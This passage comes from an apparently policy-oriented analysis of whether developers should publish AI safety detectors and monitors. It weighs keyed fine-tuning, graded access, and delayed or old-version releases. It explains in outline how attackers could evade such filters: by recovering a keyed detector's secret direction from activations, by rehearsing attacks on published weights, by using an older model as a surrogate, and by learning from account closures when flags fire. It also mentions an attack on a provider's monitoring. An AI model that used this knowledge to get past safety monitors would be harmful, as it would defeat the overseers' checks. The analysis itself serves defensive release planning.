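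Replacing the key means fine-tuning the chatbot again, which took about four hours on one GPU for a model with 7 billion parameters. That is far more work than changing a password, but doing it every week could be practical. Fine-tuning also made the chatbot slightly worse at some tasks. Its score on a programming test, for example, fell from 82.3% to 80.1%.

The provider has to keep the fine-tuned weights private, because anyone who had them could compare activations for harmful and harmless responses and probably work out the secret direction. The method therefore suits a company that hosts an openly available base model, but it doesn't make the detector safe to publish. Outsiders can build keyed copies and test them, but the miss rate ranged from 24% to 59% depending on the pair of keys, so the average may be a poor guide to any one deployment.

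The test also assumed that attackers never learn which responses the detector flags. A provider that closes an account right after a flag gives attackers that information. Waiting before acting, or acting on several flags together, would reveal less but leave the account open longer.

Keys can work better on simpler tasks. Gmail, for example, scrambles files with a secret key, so Google could publish its file-type model and still run a private keyed version.

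### Access for chosen users

A developer might want to share a deepfake detector, which looks for signs that a video or picture is synthetic, with some people but not everyone. Journalists need to check suspicious videos quickly, but people who make deepfakes can use the detector to improve their fakes. In 2020, nine experts advising a Facebook-funded competition to build better detectors called for wider access for journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups. They also asked the organisers to consider how makers of deepfakes would adapt.

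*The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz and colleagues, 2021) proposes graded access to detectors, so that some users can get more than the general public without the developer releasing everything. For example, a newsroom might be able to submit videos and see detailed scores, while the public sees only a verdict or has no access. The proposal followed three workshops with people from the media, civil society and industry.

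The size of the approved group matters most if its members receive copies of the model. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of leaking its copy in a year. The chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 members and 63% with 100. A leaked copy gives attackers everything that publication would have, while outsiders still can't check the model. Query access is safer for large groups because the developer can cancel a stolen account. However, attackers may apply under false names, as the Nitrogen ransomware group did to buy security products.

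Developers can give a few researchers deeper access on their premises, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do with embedded assessors. METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring shows that such access can lead to repairs without publication. In the break-even example, it could provide most of F and add little to R. It would provide almost none of W, because the 500 organisations without the hosted filter would still not have it.

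### Delayed release

Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the developer privately and publish after the developer has had time to fix it, an arrangement Hall and colleagues call coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A model's developer can similarly host the model first, fix the flaws that users and testers find, and publish the weights later. Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged releases of this kind, because a developer can still change its safeguards or its plans while access is limited.

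Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much attackers would rehearse. In the break-even example, if they rehearsed 15% of their attacks, publication would prevent a net 27,500 successful attacks a year, and a six-month delay would give up about 13,750 of these. Attackers would rehearse 225,000 attacks in the first year after release, so the extra repairs would offset this loss within that year if they lowered the success rate of rehearsed attacks by about six percentage points. If attackers rehearsed only 5% of their attacks, the same delay would give up about 51,000 prevented attacks. Repairs could not offset that within a year, because even stopping every rehearsed attack would prevent fewer than 40,000 successful ones.

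A developer can also publish an old version while hosting a newer one. Small organisations then get some protection, and outsiders can study a real model. But attackers can use the old version as a surrogate for the new one, and how well that works varies greatly from one update to the next. The developer can measure this before publishing by finding inputs that evade the old version and trying them on the new one.

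Delays also tend to grow. Anderson once gave a vendor nine months to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame. A developer that announces a release date gives its staff a reason to finish repairs, but it should say in advance which test results would make it postpone or cancel the release.
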